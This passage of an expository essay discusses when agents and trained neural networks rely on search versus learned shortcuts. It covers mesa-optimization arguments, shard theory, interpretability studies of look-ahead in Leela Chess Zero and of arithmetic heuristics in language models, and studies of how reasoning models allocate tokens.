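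An agent with correct beliefs about its errors, and enough compute to use them, cannot expect to do worse by having more options or more evidence, apart from the time they take, because it can ignore them. In the artificial game, such an agent would combine its evaluations of later positions with its direct evaluation of the present one, which minimax discards. Yu and colleagues' penalty is a rough version of the same idea, because it lowers the scores most likely to be wrong.

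However, the agent has to know how unreliable its estimates are. A reader of the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected estimates still depend on the agent's prior beliefs and on its knowledge of its own errors. If the company wrongly believed that its errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would set w to 0.8 and correct an estimate of 13 to 12. It would then switch to a supplier that is worth only 9 on average.

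An agent can sometimes learn how much to discount by testing itself. Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose γ and got results close to those of the best fixed γ for each amount of data. But the right correction in one setting may be wrong in another. Yu and colleagues got their best results on grade-school math by combining the score with the penalty, but did better without the score on the other two tests.

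Calculating the right correction also takes compute. The formula for the suppliers is simple because it treats their errors as independent, but in a large game tree, the errors in millions of related positions may depend on one another. An agent might limit its search because it can't calculate how much to trust each estimate. A lack of compute would then explain the narrow search, even if the agent had enough compute to find the option with the highest estimate.

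## Shortcuts and search inside trained neural networks

In most of the programs discussed so far, a person decided when to search and when to rely on a stored estimate. In a neural network, training determines this by adjusting the parameters until the outputs are good, and the result could be a collection of shortcuts, a search procedure, or both. A network usually produces its output after a fixed number of layers, so it cannot do more computation for a hard case. If agents use shortcuts because they lack compute, training under this limit should produce many shortcuts.

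### Why training might produce search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training can do all the searching and leave a network with only the results. The paper calls a network that does its own searching a mesa-optimizer.

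They expect search to be most useful when a network faces many different situations. Their model measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building an internal search that contributes x bits in any situation, and divides the rest among N situations that each need a different policy. Each situation then gets

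(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training should settle on the x that makes this largest.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and search hardly matters. With 20, the best x is 10, so each situation gets 55 bits instead of the 50 it would get without search. With 100, training should devote everything to search, which gives each situation about 32 bits instead of 10. However, the model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which was not true of Jones's Hex networks.

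Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favor compact solutions, and that a search procedure can be a compact way to represent a complicated policy. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for finding paths. Training that strongly favored short descriptions might therefore produce a network that could solve any maze, even if it had seen only one.

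A limit on running time has the opposite effect, because it favors heuristics worked out in advance, during training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, may also favor heuristics, because it improves a network in small steps and a half-built search algorithm may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected most networks of the time to consist of finely tuned heuristics. They made an exception for games such as chess, where they thought a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well without an external search.

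### Why training might produce shortcuts

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) criticizes the argument from compactness because the usual measure of a program's complexity is its length, which ignores how long the program takes to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it happens to be in order. For ten different items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

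Human programmers like short programs because their time is limited. Gradient descent instead optimizes for the best approximate solution within a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 sequential steps. Every candidate plan that a network evaluates uses computation that could have gone toward a better shortcut. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, where search wastes little computation because no good shortcut exists.

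John Wentworth replied that search need not be so wasteful, because general methods can generate heuristics that make it efficient. Relaxation, which produced the estimates for Rubik's Cube, is one such method. Many heuristics also depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a person with a full calendar can plan a shopping trip, a workout or a meeting by first finding a free hour. A network that pursued many goals in one environment could store such a heuristic once and reuse it. Search can also be recursive, so one general procedure could handle both a problem and its parts. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for instance, might first look for a route to San Francisco.

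Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly because they define "search" differently. Vendrov means a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, while Wentworth means any process that can take a wide range of goals and return a plan for each, even if it considers few complete plans. Wentworth's reply makes search by his definition look less computationally demanding, but it still assumes that training favors compact programs, which Vendrov doubts.

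Beren Millidge also thinks generality takes a lot of computation. A direct optimizer, which searches each time it makes a choice, can switch to a new goal immediately, while an amortized one may need more training first. But the amortized optimizer can ignore any feature of the world that doesn't affect its reward, and exploit recurring patterns. Millidge therefore expects advanced systems to be mostly amortized, with some direct optimization added. He also thinks a fixed number of layers makes a powerful search inside the network difficult, though a reader objected that nobody knows what structure such a search would need.

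Shard theory, proposed by the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, describes what the values of a mostly amortized agent might look like. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so they influence the agent more in similar circumstances. The agent ends up with many learned influences on its choices, called shards, each active only in some contexts. A delivery robot rewarded for each parcel it delivers might learn to head for lit doorways, avoid stairs when carrying something heavy and return to its charger when its battery is low. The active shards together determine what the robot does, and none needs to represent "deliver as many parcels as possible". Shards can still use planning if the agent has learned to plan.

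Vendrov quotes Wentworth's objection that such a collection is far less compact than a search with a simple objective. The argument therefore again depends on how strongly training favors compactness, which theory alone has not settled.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's policy network is a good place to look for internal search because it picks strong moves without an external search, and researchers know what looking ahead in chess involves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer version with 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has computed about one square without changing the rest.

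"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should compute something about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both positions and copied its internal values for a single square from the changed position into the original. Doing this in the middle layers for the square of White's *second* move (h4 in the example) made Leela much less likely to find the *first* one, with an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Excluding the square of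 the first move and the squares that differed between the positions, the most important of the other squares had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the second white move back to the square of the first. A single number controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Setting it to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the component's 4,095 other connections to zero had much less effect.

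Other components follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. When the researchers stopped these components from passing on what the piece could do after White's second move, the probability of the right first move fell at least as sharply in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A simple program could also read White's second move from Leela's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

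These experiments are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, because changing what it had computed about a future move also changed its present choice. But the researchers chose hard tactical puzzles and followed only one line of play in each. Vendrov's definition of search requires comparing candidates, so looking along one line does not qualify. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. Hubinger and colleagues' guess about chess networks therefore seems at least partly right, although nobody has shown that Leela runs a full tree search.

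### Winning moves that the last layers reject

Leela can also find a winning move and then choose another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles, about as hard as those in the earlier study, in which the network would have chosen the right move at some intermediate layer but chose a wrong one at the end. About 46% of these puzzles end in checkmate.

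The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Information about the second move was present and affected how likely Leela was to choose the right first move. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela played a quiet move instead. A separate output of the same network, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the right move higher in 97% of cases.

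Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play. They changed the network's internal values just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 72% of the rejected solutions and, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The change also solved about a third of the puzzles no layer had solved, so it does more than restore answers the network had already found. It makes the network's play bolder in general, which helps because many puzzles reward a sacrifice.

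The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games. Leela's tournament rating is 2268 with the full network but 1670 if it stops one layer early, so the layer that rejects many of these solutions also makes it a much better player. Miłosz and colleagues trained a version only on puzzles, which was better at puzzles but weaker in games. They also found that when the original network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time.

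The network had already done enough computation to find the right move, so a shortage of compute does not directly explain these mistakes. It may still explain why the network prefers safe moves. Look-ahead limited to 15 layers will sometimes miss a defense, and a failed sacrifice usually loses the game, so a general preference for safety could make up for unreliable calculation. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's external search recovers the rejected moves if it runs long enough, but it needs more computation than it would using the move preferences from one layer earlier.

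They also ruled out a fault in the training objective. Leela's policy is trained to imitate the results of a search, and when they ran that search on the rejected puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the right move. The training games probably contained few positions like these, so the network used a heuristic that suited the positions it was trained on.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

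Addition is a better test of whether limited compute makes networks rely on shortcuts, because an exact method takes little computation. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They focused on Llama3-8B, which reads every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol.

The researchers first found the parts of the network that mattered by replacing the internal values of one part at a time with those from a different arithmetic problem. About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to get the answers right. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain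 range. Each rule is far too weak to give the answer alone, but for 226 − 68, the combined effect of many rules makes 158 the most likely answer.

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. It did not fall to zero, partly because several rules support each answer. When the model got a sum wrong, relevant rules usually still applied, but they gave the right answer slightly less support than usual.

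Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They also examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different stages of training. Its rules appeared gradually and already accounted for most of its accuracy in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. The rules had not replaced an earlier, more general method.

Lack of compute when the model answers is a poor explanation for these narrow rules. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce one symbol, while subtracting three-digit numbers by hand takes only a few steps. The network has room for an exact method, but training did not produce one. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' point about small steps, since each narrow rule improves the answers a little by itself. How the model reads numbers may also matter, because the method children learn works on separate digits,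 and Llama3-8B does not receive numbers as separate digits.

Later work found more order than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them using a method called the Clock algorithm. On a clock with ten hours, for example, moving the hand five hours forward from 7 takes it past the top to 2, the last digit of 7 + 5. Circles of different sizes, combined with a straight line that represents how large the number is, determine the whole answer. In one model, some layers build the helix for the sum and later layers read the answer from it.

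The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 2 seems to follow a narrow rule, but it could also be detecting one position on the ten-hour clock. If so, the shortcuts are parts of a fairly general method that the network carries out imprecisely. However, Nikankin and colleagues regard such circular patterns as only part of the mechanism. They also studied all four arithmetic operations, while the Clock algorithm covers addition.

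### Longer reasoning on harder problems

Many language models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, which loosens the limit set by the number of layers. Each new token, a word or part of a word, takes another pass through the network, and the model can use everything it has written so far. It can therefore try one approach, reject it and try another. How much it writes before stopping might show whether it matches its effort to how much further reasoning is likely to help.

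In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models 3,000 problems in which two of up to 16 switches control a light. Given a rule such as "the light is on if both are on", the model has to identify the two switches from a series of trials. It can test one pair of switches at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit.

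The models mostly tested pairs when there were few switches, and used elimination more often as the number grew. They used elimination less when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on" (XOR) or its opposite, and the Qwen models hardly used it for those rules. The researchers see this as a sensible response to the work involved, and conclude that models can learn to balance accuracy against effort without an explicit reward for saving computation.

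Elimination might be harder for XOR because the model has to keep track of pairs of switches. Suppose eight of the 16 switches are on and so is the light. If the rule is that both switches must be on, the model can cross out the eight that are off, which leaves eight switches and 28 of the 120 possible pairs. Under XOR, 64 pairs remain and the model cannot cross out any single switch. XOR trials are still more informative on average. When the light-on and light-off results are weighted by how often they occur, a trial like this leaves about 60 pairs under XOR and 77 under the first rule.

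DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, was almost always right. DeepSeek V3, which had no such training, did worse on XOR and its opposite as the number of switches grew, and it soon failed when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. R1 wrote more when there were more switches or trials. This shows that the extra tokens were useful, but not that R1 used an efficient number, since almost any method of checking a longer list takes more writing. Hu and colleagues did not calculate the best method for each problem or vary the penalty for using tokens. They also acknowledge that models may write more because they have trouble keeping track of information, not because they are allocating effort.

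*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist Separating Difficulty Registration from Deliberation Allocation* (Wang, 2026) compared people with six reasoning models using existing data. On 400 visual puzzles, the models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). Across attempts at the same puzzle, people spent about 27% longer when they succeeded, while the models wrote about 26% more when they failed.

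| Task | Longer attempts by people | Longer attempts by models |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | successful | failed |
| Everyday physical and social reasoning | successful, but not clearly | failed |
| Relations between items | successful | successful when analyzed separately, failed when analyzed with people |

The last result is uncertain because each model made only five to eight mistakes on that task. On the visual puzzles, people who failed sometimes gave up quickly. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the answer grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful ones of the same length.

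These results don't establish that people stop when further thought seems hopeless and models don't. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the data cannot show how one model's successes and failures differ on the same puzzle. Also, if another thousand tokens solve one puzzle in five, using them may be worthwhile even though four of the five attempts will be long failures.

Wang therefore proposes randomly assigning different token limits to repeated attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model solved 40% of problems with 1,000 tokens, 55% with 4,000 and 56% with 16,000. The last 12,000 tokens would have added only one percentage point, so if the model usually wrote 16,000, it would be using most of them for little gain in accuracy. Wang cites a 2026 study by Ivan Vankov and colleagues in which more reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy in five of six tasks, but that result is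 not enough to determine where any particular model should have stopped.

Models working as agents also have to decide how much to read before acting. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) simulated 121 software edits. One policy estimated what each task required, tried a minimal solution, and read more only if that failed. It completed every edit, as did the most successful ordinary policy, but cost 85% less. In a smaller test with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, unnecessary reading was less of a problem.

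Whether a model uses too many tokens also depends on what its training penalizes. Hu and colleagues describe DeepSeek R1's training as rewarding correct final answers. If nothing in training penalizes length, even a tiny chance of correcting a mistake justifies writing another thousand tokens. That computation may therefore be worthwhile by the training objective but not for the person who has to wait and pay for it.
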